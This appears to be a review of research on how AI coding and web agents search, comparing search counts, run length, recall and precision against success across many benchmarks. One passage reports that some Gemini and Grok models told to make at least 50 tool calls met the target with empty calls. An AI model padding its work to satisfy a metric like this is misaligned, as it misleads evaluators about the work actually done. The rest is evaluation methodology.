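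Between those two, models with similar scores used very different numbers of tokens. GPT-5.4 came fifth with 62.8% and about 0.8 million tokens, while DeepSeek-V3.2 came eighth with 60.9% and 3.1 million. Qwen3-Coder-Next used the most, at 8.1 million tokens and 154 turns per problem, and came 24th with 54.4%. The list mixes harnesses and effort settings, and the gaps between neighbouring entries are often too small to trust, but high token use was common among both strong and weak models.

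Similarly, Datacurve reported in May 2026 that pass rates on DeepSWE, its 113-task benchmark, had no strong correlation with tokens, running time or cost. On SWE Atlas, by contrast, cost per task generally rose with the pass rate in the question and test-writing parts. Gemini 3 Flash cost about $0.35 per task and passed about 15% of its runs, while GPT-5.4 cost about $1.90 and passed about 40%. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were exceptions, as they cost more than GPT-5.4 but did not score higher. Cost also depends on each company's prices, so it is a poor measure of how much an agent searched.

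### Evidence from web search

The largest comparison with actual search counts concerns web pages instead of code. In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) gave 16 models the same 100 research tasks, instructions and five web tools. Each model attempted each task once, for 1,600 runs in total. An automatic checker compared every answer with the web pages it cited and scored the answer out of 100.

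The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 68.8 and made the fewest searches, 9.5 per run. The worst, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 32.9 with 20.9 searches. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also made few searches, 11.4, and scored only 33.3. Two DeepSeek models scored nearly the same, 54.4 and 53.9, but made 13.8 and 22.0 searches.

Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between searches and score is about −0.21, calculated from the published averages. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite to +1 for identical. With so few models, it would need to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. The result does not support the claim that better models search more, and it is too weak to show that they search less.

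Liu and colleagues also correlated eleven measures of behaviour with the score across all 1,600 runs. The strongest correlation was 0.14, for the number of links in the final answer. This analysis pools different tasks and models, so opposite effects could partly cancel out.

GPT-6.1-Sol may have searched less because its searches were more productive. It opened 1.4 pages per search, compared with about 0.5 for GLM-4.7-Flash. This ratio does not explain the whole ranking, because Nemotron-3-Ultra opened 1.7 pages per search and came twelfth. Search habits on the web also may not carry over to codebases, where an agent can list every file and follow exact references between files.

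### Which process metrics predicted research performance

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of process metrics on AI research agents. It compared six strategies for improving machine-learning code, all using GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. Each strategy had 100 attempts to improve the starting program. There were three rounds for each of 18 tasks, for a total of 324 runs. The researchers calculated 12 process metrics for each run and correlated them with the final improvement on held-out data.

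Four metrics had a statistically significant correlation:

| Metric | Meaning | Rank correlation with final improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the improvement curve | The best result so far, averaged over the run | +0.784 |
| First-improvement step | How long the agent took to beat the starting program | −0.291 |
| Effective dimension | How many different directions the code changes took | −0.140 |
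| Exploration reach | How far the code moved from the starting program | +0.115 |

The first correlation is partly built in, because an agent that reaches a good result early and keeps it will score well on both measures. The last two are weak. Their p-values are 0.011 and 0.039, while a standard correction for testing 12 metrics would require a p-value below about 0.004. The most reliable independent finding is that agents that improved the program sooner tended to finish with better results.

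Performance had almost no correlation with the number of distinct types of solution an agent tried (+0.012) or with token use (−0.005). The study uses "exploration" to mean trying different versions of a program, so these metrics do not measure how widely an agent searched a repository. It also used only one model, so it cannot show how stronger and weaker models differ.

Broad exploration did seem to help on some tasks. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks by how often small changes brought an improvement. A simple strategy of keeping only changes that helped ranked first of seven where improvements were common but sixth where they were rare. The researchers later added the seventh strategy, which began the same way but switched to exploring several versions once progress stalled, and it had the highest average improvement overall. The value of exploring widely may depend on the task, and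 the same may be true of searching a codebase.

### Figures for directories visited

None of these studies reports how many distinct directories an agent visited, so there is no direct evidence that stronger models visit more. The closest figures for code are nilenso's counts of directory listings. GPT-5 listed directories most often, at 3.9 times per run, followed by GLM 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model, came third even though it made the most searches overall. These counts include repeat listings of the same directory and miss directories where an agent opened a file without listing the contents.

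Liu and colleagues counted the different web domains in each run, which is closer to a measure of spread. GPT-6-Luna-Pro had the second-highest score, 65.9, and averaged 5.4 domains. Kimi-K2.6 averaged the most domains, 9.2, and scored 51.9. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between domains and score is about +0.25, again too weak to distinguish from chance.

Web domains are only loosely comparable to directories. A research task may require several independent sources, while the number of directories a coding task requires depends partly on how developers arranged the project's files. An agent making the same change could visit one directory in a project that keeps a feature's code, settings and tests together, and six in a project that spreads them out.

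## Whether successful runs are longer than failed ones

A coding agent's failed runs are usually longer than its successful ones. Task difficulty may explain this, because agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps even when the agent solves them. When different agents attempt the same task, the successful ones take slightly more steps on average, so the length of failed runs is not good evidence that a high search count is a sign of inefficiency.

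### Failed runs are longer on average

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs by agents built on three harnesses, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the same kind of bug reports. Failed runs were longer on average in all six combinations of harness and benchmark.

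| Harness | Benchmark | Steps in successful runs | Steps in failed runs | Failed runs longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Lite | 61.0 | 79.9 | 31.0% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54.1 | 98.6 | 82.5% |
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158.4 | 178.3 | 12.6% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152.0 | 180.1 | 18.5% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87.2 | 136.5 | 56.6% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 146.6 | 220.9 | 50.7% |

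Majgaonkar and colleagues count each thought, action and result as a separate step, so their steps are smaller than those in most studies. The invented ten-call run at the start would have up to 30 steps by this rule.

Failed runs also varied more in length. On SWE-bench Lite, the failed Prometheus runs ranged from 33 to 691 steps, with a standard deviation of 100.8, compared with 34.6 for the successful runs. Some failed runs were therefore short, and a minority of very long ones raised the average.

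The contrast can be much sharper in web research. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a DeepSeek agent succeeded on 97.2% of the tasks where it finished within 20 actions, but on only 14.1% of those where it took 61 to 100. According to the paper, run length reflects both task difficulty and the agent's behaviour, so these figures don't show that shorter runs would succeed more often.

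### Failed runs often change the right file

Failed runs may be long because the agent never finds the code it needs. Majgaonkar and colleagues tested this by comparing the files each agent changed with the files in the reference solution. Between 72% and 81% of failed runs on SWE-bench Lite changed every file that the reference solution changed, as did 59% to 67% of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified. Among successful runs, 92% to 97% did so.

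Failed runs miss the right file much more often than successful ones, but most failures have another cause. More failed runs may have found the right file than these figures show, because an agent that read the file and then edited a different one counts as a miss.

A run can still fail because the agent spends too long searching. One task was to fix a bug in Pylint, a Python code checker, that made it ignore the user's list of files to skip when searching folders recursively. The Prometheus agent worked out that Pylint applied the list too late and planned a suitable change. It then kept gathering information about how Pylint handled its settings until it hit a limit, and never wrote the fix. The OpenHands agent solved the same task with one large edit.

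### The pattern reverses within tasks

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) tests whether the link between length and failure holds after controlling for task difficulty. It analyses 9,374 runs by 19 agents built from eight harnesses and 14 models or sets of models. Each agent attempted the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once, apart from a few missing runs.

The first analysis was a within-agent comparison of each agent's successful runs with its failed runs on other tasks. Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%. The size of the gap had no obvious relationship to how good the agent was.

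| Harness and model | Tasks solved | Failed runs longer by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 14.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | 15.1% | 20.4% |
| Sonar, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 30.5% |
| Trae, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.5% | 65.1% |
| SWE-agent, LM-32B | 40.2% | 111.9% |

The harness seems to affect the gap too. Failed runs by Kimi K2 were 27.6% longer than its successful ones in OpenHands and 89.2% longer in CodeSweep.

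This result is not fully independent of the earlier study, because the two probably share the runs of two agents. Both teams took runs from SWE-bench's public collection, and these two agents (OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet) each have the same pass rate in both papers. The other 17 agents add new evidence.

Task difficulty could explain much of the gap, because every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer of the 19 agents solved. The correlations between run length and a task's solve rate ranged from −0.13 to −0.57.

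Mehtiyev and Assunção then made a within-task comparison between agents that solved a task and agents that failed it. This is possible only for tasks with both outcomes. No agent solved 55 of the tasks and every agent solved 29, which left 416 contested tasks. On these, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, a difference of about 11%. (The paper reports 10.0% because it divides the gap by the successful average.) Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

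### How both comparisons can be right

The direction can reverse, as in this invented example. A strong agent and a weak agent each attempt an easy task twice and a hard task twice.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps per run, solves it both times | 60 steps per run, solves it once |
| Weak agent | 20 steps per run, solves it once | 50 steps per run, never solves it |

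The same eight runs give different answers depending on how an evaluator groups them.

| Runs compared | Average of successful runs | Average of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, both tasks | (30 + 30 + 60) / 3 = 40 | 60 |
| Weak agent, both tasks | 20 | (20 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 40 |
| Easy task, both agents | (30 + 30 + 20) / 3 = 26.7 | 20 |
| Hard task, both agents | 60 | (60 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 53.3 |
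| All eight runs | (30 + 30 + 60 + 20) / 4 = 35 | (60 + 20 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 45 |

For each agent, failed runs are 20 steps longer than successful ones, because most failures come from the hard task. On each task, successful runs are 6.7 steps longer, because most successes come from the strong agent, which takes more steps on every task. When all eight runs are pooled, failed runs are again longer.

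But length makes no difference to success in this example. The strong agent takes 60 steps on the hard task and the weak agent takes 20 on the easy one, whether they succeed or fail. Both gaps come entirely from which agents and tasks the comparisons include. Real runs are less uniform, but the example shows that neither comparison can establish whether a given agent would do better by working longer.

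### What the within-task comparison can establish

Differences between agents make it hard to tell whether extra steps help an agent succeed, but a measure of capability should capture those differences. Run length passes the same-task validity test described earlier, though only weakly. Successful runs were 4.4 steps longer on average, but on 37% of the contested tasks they were no longer than the failed ones.

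The result may also be out of date. The newest models Mehtiyev and Assunção list include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A sample with more recent models that take few actions, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, might show a smaller or reversed gap.

Steps also include actions other than searches, so a successful run could be longer because the agent tested its fix more thoroughly. With the same model, agents in the OpenHands harness made more searches, while those in SWE-agent wrote more scripts to reproduce the bug. Claude 4 Sonnet's pass rates in these two harnesses were only 3.8 percentage points apart, at 70.4% and 66.6%.

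Finally, each agent attempted each task only once, so chance partly decided which agents counted as successful. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. An agent's pass rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. This noise makes strong and weak agents harder to tell apart, so it probably shrinks the within-task gap rather than creating it.

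### Reading before editing

Two runs of the same length can be very different. On one task from the Astropy astronomy library, two agents each took 32 steps. Kimi K2 in CodeSweep read the code first, tried several fixes that failed, and eventually succeeded. GPT-4 in SWE-agent made its first edit at step 1, then alternated between edits and errors until it gave up.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents' behavior during a run predicted their pass rates better than run length did. They correlated three behaviors with the share of tasks each of the 19 agents solved.

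| Habit | Correlation with share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on tests and other checks | +0.50 |

The agent using Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit after 9.4 steps on average, while the one using Claude 3 Opus usually began editing immediately. This gives some support to the idea that stronger agents investigate more, at least before editing. But the measure counts all steps before the first edit, not just searches, so an agent that opened nine files would get the same count as one that ran nine text searches.

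With only 19 agents, the correlations are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the checking correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.8. Doubao-Seed-Code in Trae was a clear exception, solving 78% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on checks. The correlations also don't show that making an agent wait before editing would help it, because newer models may both read more before editing and solve more tasks for unrelated reasons.

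The agents' habits hardly changed with the size of the fix a task required. Among six agents examined more closely, those that edited early did so on simple and complex tasks alike, and the stronger ones spent 35% to 37% of their steps on checks at every level of complexity. Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitoring system could use early edits to flag runs that are likely to fail. However, if an agent edits early on nearly every task, an early edit is better evidence of which agent is working than of whether the run will fail.

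### Simple tasks that no agent solved

Twelve of the 55 tasks that no agent solved looked easy. The reference solution for each changed at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators estimated that a developer would need less than an hour for each task, and less than 15 minutes for four of them. Every agent solved another 25 tasks with fixes of about the same size.

Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' runs on 12 tasks and found that the agents had located the right file on all of them and edited it on ten. The agents failed ten of the tasks because they misjudged where in the program to make the change or how far it should extend. On another, the agent abandoned a correct fix, and on the last it did not know the right commands for the typesetting system TeX.

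One task came from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution setting for display on high-resolution screens. It then saved the doubled value, so the setting doubled again every time a user saved and reloaded the chart. The reference solution restores the original value before saving, in three lines. The best agent worked for 61 steps, found the right file and understood why the value doubled, but it tried to prevent the doubling by editing four other files that control the display. More searching might have shown it that the fix belonged in the file it had already found.

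### Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task

Running one agent several times on the same task keeps both the agent and the difficulty fixed. In the most relevant study of this kind, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenHands to run eight models four times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each model and task, they ranked the four runs by tokens used instead of steps and compared success rates across the ranks.

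Runs that used the second-fewest tokens on a task succeeded slightly more often than those that used the fewest. Using more tokens than that brought no further improvement, even though the highest token count for a task was typically about twice the lowest.

This comparison probably understates how closely cost and success are related when the outcome is uncertain. If an agent solves a task in all four runs, or in none, its success rate is the same at every rank, so averaging these tasks with the others shrinks any difference. Searching and reading took up only 30% of the rounds in Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs.

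High token use looked worse when comparing different tasks, because tasks that used more tokens on average had lower success rates, just as longer runs by the same agent fail more often. Human estimates of difficulty would not have been enough to correct for this, because their rank correlation with token use was only 0.32. Of the tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

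*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) looked only at cases where the same model both solved and failed the same task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office, web and software tasks that 22 models attempted three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 515 had mixed outcomes.

For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's score is the number of tools in both the run and the list, divided by the number in either. If a run uses five tools and the list has four, with three shared, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Adjusting for run length reduced the gap only to 0.053, so length accounted for little of the difference in tools.

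Lee does not report whether successful or failed runs were longer. The score does not depend on how often an agent uses a tool, so one text search counts the same as 20. Lee argues that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure, but the gap between successful and failed runs became clear only late in the runs, when some may already have been going wrong. Lee acknowledges that some other difference between the runs could cause both the change of tools and the failure.

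### How many repeated runs are needed

Most combinations of agent and task can't be used for this kind of comparison because every run has the same outcome. Only 22.5% of combinations had mixed outcomes in Lee's data. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, 28.0% did after three attempts.

More attempts per task can reveal more mixed cases, where an agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. As *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) points out, an agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing all of its first eight attempts (0.9⁸). With only three attempts, the chance of failing them all is 73%. Some tasks that look impossible for an agent may therefore be ones it would occasionally solve.

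*Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger collection of repeated runs, about 154,000 by 38 models, with five runs for each model and task. The main part covers 21 models on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, or 25,851 combinations of model and task. Even if only a tenth of these combinations had both successful and failed runs, an evaluator could make about 2,600 comparisons of search counts between successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task.

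Prompts that set a target number of tool calls would complicate comparisons between models. Gupta and colleagues found it helpful to give Claude models a target such as at least 50 calls. When they gave the same prompt to Gemini and Grok models, the models met the target with empty calls in many runs. Comparing repeated runs under one prompt avoids part of this problem, but a target could still make successful and failed runs more similar in length.

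### What agents do with the extra steps

Bai and colleagues studied repeated runs and found that agents reopened and re-edited the same files much more in the more expensive ones. This suggests that some of the extra work was redundant, although an agent also has good reasons to return to a file, such as checking an edit.

Agents also take extra steps to repair mistakes. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, reports that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed attempts took 12. A failed run can therefore grow longer after the agent has finished searching, because the agent keeps trying to fix a mistake.

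Limits on a run also affect its length. An agent can stop when it judges that it has solved the task, but a stuck agent may continue until the harness stops it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. Among failed runs on tasks the agent solved two to six times, every run that reached the step limit was in the longest third.

However, models differ in how they fail. In *ScienceIDE*, unsuccessful runs by a Qwen model averaged 48.5 minutes, and 37.3% of all its attempts used up the budget. Unsuccessful runs by a Haiku model averaged 7.7 minutes and never ran out of time. Similarly, the small model in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* usually failed by submitting a fix that did not pass the tests, and the time limit ended only 0.4% of its failed runs.

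An agent that keeps working after writing a correct fix can end up with a worse result or a better one. Gupta and colleagues describe a run on a task from Django, a web framework, in which Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct fix 15% of the way through. It later replaced the fix with a more complicated one, made three further edits and failed. On an Astropy task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a correct fix 13% of the way through its run. It temporarily removed the fix to test the original code, found an unrelated bug, and finished with a version that passed the tests and fixed both bugs. Both runs would have passed if they had stopped after the first edit.

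## Measuring searches against the code the task required

A search that finds the faulty function adds as much to a search count as one that finds nothing useful. An evaluator can tell them apart by working out which code the task required and checking how much of it the agent found. Results from benchmarks that do this suggest that agents solve more tasks when they find more of the required code, and that opening some irrelevant code does less harm than missing important code. The number of searches is a poor guide to how much required code an agent finds or how much irrelevant code it opens.

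### Search recall and search precision

Search recall is the share of the required code that the agent found. Search precision is the share of what the agent opened that was required.

- search recall = required items opened / all required items
- search precision = required items opened / all items opened

An item can be a file, a function or a line of code. Suppose a task requires five files, and two agents, D and E, each run 20 searches.

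| Agent | Searches | Files opened | Required files opened | Search recall | Search precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 | 8 | 4 | 4/5 = 80% | 4/8 = 50% |
| E | 20 | 25 | 1 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/25 = 4% |

The agents have the same search count, although D found four times as much of the required code and opened about a third as many files. An evaluator needs both recall and precision, because an agent can reach 100% recall by opening every file in the repository, and 100% precision by opening only one required file. Some benchmarks combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 62% for D and 7% for E. F1 weights recall and precision equally, which makes sense only if missing required code is about as bad as reading extra code.

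Recall also depends on the size of the item counted. An agent that opens the right file but prints the wrong part of it has perfect file recall and zero line recall.

### Where the required code comes from

The simplest way to identify the files a task required is to take the ones that the reference solution changes. (Scale AI uses a similar measure for edits, checking whether an agent changed every necessary file in a refactoring task.) But an agent usually has to read more code than it changes, for example to learn what a function expects from its callers. Experts can add this code by hand, or an evaluator can collect the code that agents read in several successful runs.

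The choice of required files can change a run's scores. In the invented run at the start, the agent opened `discounts.py`, `text.py`, `checkout.py` and `test_discounts.py`, and changed only `discounts.py`. Suppose an expert adds `text.py` to the required files because `discounts.py` calls a function in it. Suppose also that two other agents solved the task, and both read `discounts.py`, `text.py`, `test_discounts.py` and a settings file.

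| Source of the required code | Required files | File recall | File precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1 | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Expert annotation | 2 | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Successful runs | 4 | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |

By the first standard, three of the four files count as wasted, including the tests that the agent read before changing the code. A careful agent therefore loses precision for checking its work. Precision is even lower for directories, at 17%, because the reference solution changed a file in only one of the six that the agent visited. Two of the others, the top directory and `shop`, were on the path to that one.

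The effect is just as large in real data. Across 16,758 runs by seven models, agents opened an average of 76% of the files that the reference solution changed. Adding files that contain direct callers or callees of the changed functions made the required set almost 12 times as large, and recall fell to 29%. The models' ranking by recall stayed the same. Recall figures from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, but a ranking within one benchmark may be more reliable.

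Recall is also undefined when a task requires nothing from the repository, because the formula then divides by zero. *Agent Retrieval Bench*, a set of 427 samples from 25 repositories, includes cases where the right choice is to retrieve nothing. Current confidence scores do not reliably identify these cases.

### How three benchmarks define it

For *ContextBench* (2026), expert developers annotated the code needed for 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories. The selection favours hard tasks and fixes that touch many files or distant parts of the code. The developers started from each reference solution and traced the code it depended on, which came to about four files and 460 lines per task. As a check, GPT-5 tried several times to write a fix after seeing only the annotated code. If any attempt passed the tests, a second developer removed unnecessary code from the annotation. Otherwise, up to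 two more developers annotated the task, and the group agreed on a final version.

The annotation starts from one known fix, so an agent with a different valid fix could lose recall for skipping code it did not need. *ContextBench* tests this on 82 tasks that each have two passing fixes. The code required for the two fixes overlapped by 95% on average (the code in both sets divided by the code in either). However, the two fixes in each pair were semantically equivalent, so the test does not cover fixes that work in different ways.

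Agents tend to make their changes in the same place. In the analysis of 16,758 runs, the successful models all changed exactly the same functions on 94% of the 350 tasks that at least two models solved. They may still have read different code before making those changes.

*SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the required code from successful runs instead. It covers 848 issues from 203 repositories in ten programming languages, each with at least two successful runs by strong models. The researchers started with the lines that all of an issue's successful runs had read. A language model then picked out further code that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The required code averages 4.3 files per issue, while the reference solution changes an average of 1.4.

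This method gives agents credit for reading useful code that they don't change. But it leaves out issues that agents rarely or never solve, and it favours agents that search as the successful ones did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a valid solution may rely on other code.

A third approach lets agents propose the required code. *VulContextBench* (2026) contains 111 code changes that introduced security flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each proposed the surrounding code needed to recognise the flaw, and an annotator checked every block. GPT-5.5 then identified the flaw in 27.0% of samples when given only the change, and in 75.1% when also given the required code. The required code was useful as a whole, but the test doesn't show that every block was necessary. GPT-5.5 also helped propose the code, so the selection may suit that model better than others.

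### Searching more and finding less

*ContextBench* compares four models, all running in mini-SWE-agent, on 500 of its tasks. In the table below, a retrieval step is a step in which the agent looked at code. Recall and precision describe the code the agent had gathered by the time it submitted its fix.

| Model | Retrieval steps per task | Lines per step | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Pass rate |
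|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.4 | 29.7 | 72.0% | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 119.3 | 68.2% | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 22.2 | 12.0 | 66.0% | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 26.3 | 58.7% | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |

Devstral 2, a coding model from Mistral, took almost four times as many retrieval steps as GPT-5 but found much less of the required code. Across the four models, the rank correlation between retrieval steps and pass rate is exactly zero, but file recall ranks the models in the same order as pass rate. These results are weak evidence on their own because they cover only four models.

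The amount of code read per step explains much of the difference. Multiplying the first two columns gives roughly 700 lines per task for GPT-5, 430 for Sonnet 4.5, 270 for Devstral 2 and 200 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rank in the same order by line recall. At least for these models, the number of lines read would therefore have been a better guide to recall than the number of steps.

The ranking of models by retrieval steps also varied across studies. GPT-5 made over three times as many searches as Gemini 2.5 Pro in nilenso's data, but took fewer retrieval steps in this study. The tasks, harnesses and counting rules all differ, so it is unclear which caused the reversal.

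Precision also gives a misleading ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest line precision and the lowest pass rate, partly because it read so little. In the earlier model of three agents, agent C stopped after two searches, and giving up would not have lowered its precision.

Low precision did not seem to hurt GPT-5 either when it ran in five different harnesses. Its file precision was 70.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 33.6% in Prometheus, but it solved 47.2% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 51.2% in Prometheus, a difference within the margin of error. *ContextBench* concludes that the more elaborate harnesses may be over-engineered for finding code, because none of them consistently beat simple shell commands.

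### File recall and line recall

Zhang and colleagues measure searching separately from fixing. Each agent explores the repository and returns the five regions of code it considers most relevant. The scores therefore measure what the agent chose to report, which may be much less than it read.

To test whether the scores matter for repair, the researchers gave a separate agent only those five regions of the repository and asked it to fix the issue. The repair rates below come from 150 issues. All the searching agents used GPT-5.4.

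| Source of the regions | File recall | Line recall | Line precision | Issues repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Keyword search (TF-IDF) | 14.0% | 4.9% | 11.7% | 26.0% |
| AweAgent | 68.2% | 14.0% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| OpenHands | 64.5% | 17.9% | 48.9% | 47.7% |
| Claude Code | 66.7% | 15.4% | 59.8% | 48.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 64.0% | 15.1% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
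| Codex | 64.9% | 19.4% | 52.3% | 50.3% |
| CoSIL | 54.4% | 78.8% | 58.1% | 59.3% |
| The required code | 92.3% | 95.3% | 100% | 59.7% |

The five general-purpose agents, including AweAgent and Codex, found about two thirds of the required files but less than a fifth of the required lines. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that agents search too narrowly. The format probably accounts for part of the gap. The required code averages 1,578 lines per issue, or more than 300 lines per region, so an agent that returns five individual functions will miss most of the lines even if they are the right functions.

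Line recall can understate what an agent found. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a function overflowed when it multiplied two large integers. The required code was 26 lines long, with 21 lines around the faulty calculation and five in a test file. Claude Code returned the whole function and the relevant tests, but its line recall was 58% because the required range continued for 11 lines past the region it returned. Codex returned a narrower range that still included the line to fix, and scored 50%.

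CoSIL, which searches a map of how parts of the code refer to each other, had by far the highest line recall of the searching agents. On the scikit-learn issue it returned the entire source file, along with four irrelevant ones. The repairing agent made almost as many repairs with CoSIL's regions as with the required code itself, so returning more lines seems to have helped. However, the repairing agent could see only the code it was given. In an ordinary run, an agent that has found the right file can read the rest of it, so low line recall should matter less.

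Across all 14 sources of regions in the study, file recall had a correlation of 0.93 with the repair rate, and line recall had a correlation of 0.62. Much of the correlation comes from the wide gap between the agents and the simpler methods. Among the five general-purpose agents, AweAgent had the highest file recall and the lowest repair rate. Each repair rate has a margin of error of about eight points, so the test can separate good searching from bad but can't reliably rank agents that search about equally well.

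Recall also did not distinguish between two models of different sizes. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 had a file recall of 65.5% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had 64.9%, while GPT-5.4-mini had the higher line recall.

### Too little code or too much

Zhang and colleagues then showed the repairing agent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the required code regions. In a second version of the experiment, they replaced the missing regions with random code from elsewhere in the repository. They ran both versions with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini on 150 easier issues and 150 harder ones.

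On the easier issues, the repair rate stayed low until the agent could see half of the required code, then rose sharply between 50% and 75%. This suggests that an agent often needs several pieces of code together before it can write a correct fix. If so, the last few useful searches may raise the repair rate more than the first few.

Irrelevant code lowered the repair rate most, by 7 to 9 points, when the agent had no other code. Once the agent could see at least 75% of the required code, irrelevant code made almost no difference. On the harder issues, the repair rate changed much less in either version, probably because the models could not have fixed many of them even with all the required code.

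The experiment supports giving recall more weight than precision, but only for modest amounts of irrelevant code. The random code only replaced the missing code, so when the agent saw 75% of the required code, about a quarter of what it saw was irrelevant. Real agents often read far more irrelevant code. In the analysis of 16,758 runs, they opened roughly 8 to 12 times as many files as the reference solution changed. Random code may also be easier to ignore than the similar-looking code that a real search returns.

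On the easier issues, agents did worse with 25% of the required code than with none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized parts of some of these well-known projects in training, and that a small, incomplete piece of code interfered with their recall. Issues that a model can solve without searching can make search look less useful than it would be in an unfamiliar repository.

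### Telling an agent that it has found the right file

An agent can open the right file without recognising that it is relevant. One experiment tested this with GPT-5 in the SWE-agent harness on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Whenever the agent opened a file that the reference solution changed, a message confirmed that the file was relevant. The pass rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%.

The message revealed part of the answer, so this method can't be used on a new bug. A second version, which used no reference solution, sent the message when the agent opened a file that at least three of six other models had also opened on the same task. With these messages, GPT-5 solved 69.0% of the tasks. It solved 39 that it had failed without them and failed 24 that it had solved without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). About half the messages pointed to files that the reference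 solution did not change, which may have misled the agent on some tasks.

In both versions, the agent had opened the file before the message arrived. The improvement therefore came from knowing which of its findings mattered, and neither search recall nor a search count measures that.

### Finding the evidence and still failing

Many failed runs change the right file, as the comparison of successful and failed runs showed. How often poor searching causes failure depends on the benchmark. GPT-5, running in SWE-agent, missed more than half of the required files or functions in 11% of its failed runs on SWE-bench Verified and in 60% of those on SWE-PolyBench, which covers Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The required code included only what the reference solution changed. Low search recall could therefore explain many of GPT-5's failures on SWE-PolyBench, but few on SWE-bench Verified.

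Agents can also lose track of code they have found. *ContextBench* asked each agent to list the code it considered essential before submitting a fix, and measured how much of the code it had found earlier went unused. This "usage drop" was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but about 0.43 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2, the two models with the lowest pass rates. Sonnet 4.5 reread the same code more than any other model but had the highest pass rate, so repeated reading does not always indicate poor performance.

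Web agents show the same gap between finding evidence and using it. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, built 750 tasks in which the first page an agent sees often suggests the wrong decision. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent checks the customer's order history. They tested eight models on a sample of 115 tasks and measured search recall as investigation accuracy, the share of required pages that the agent visited.

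All eight models barely investigated the tasks about suspicious Wikipedia edits. They scored between 28.6% and 33.3%, but these tasks require three or four pages and the first can load automatically, so an agent that never clicked a link could score 25% to 33%. The same problem would arise with code if a harness put a required file in the agent's first prompt and the evaluator counted it as a successful search.

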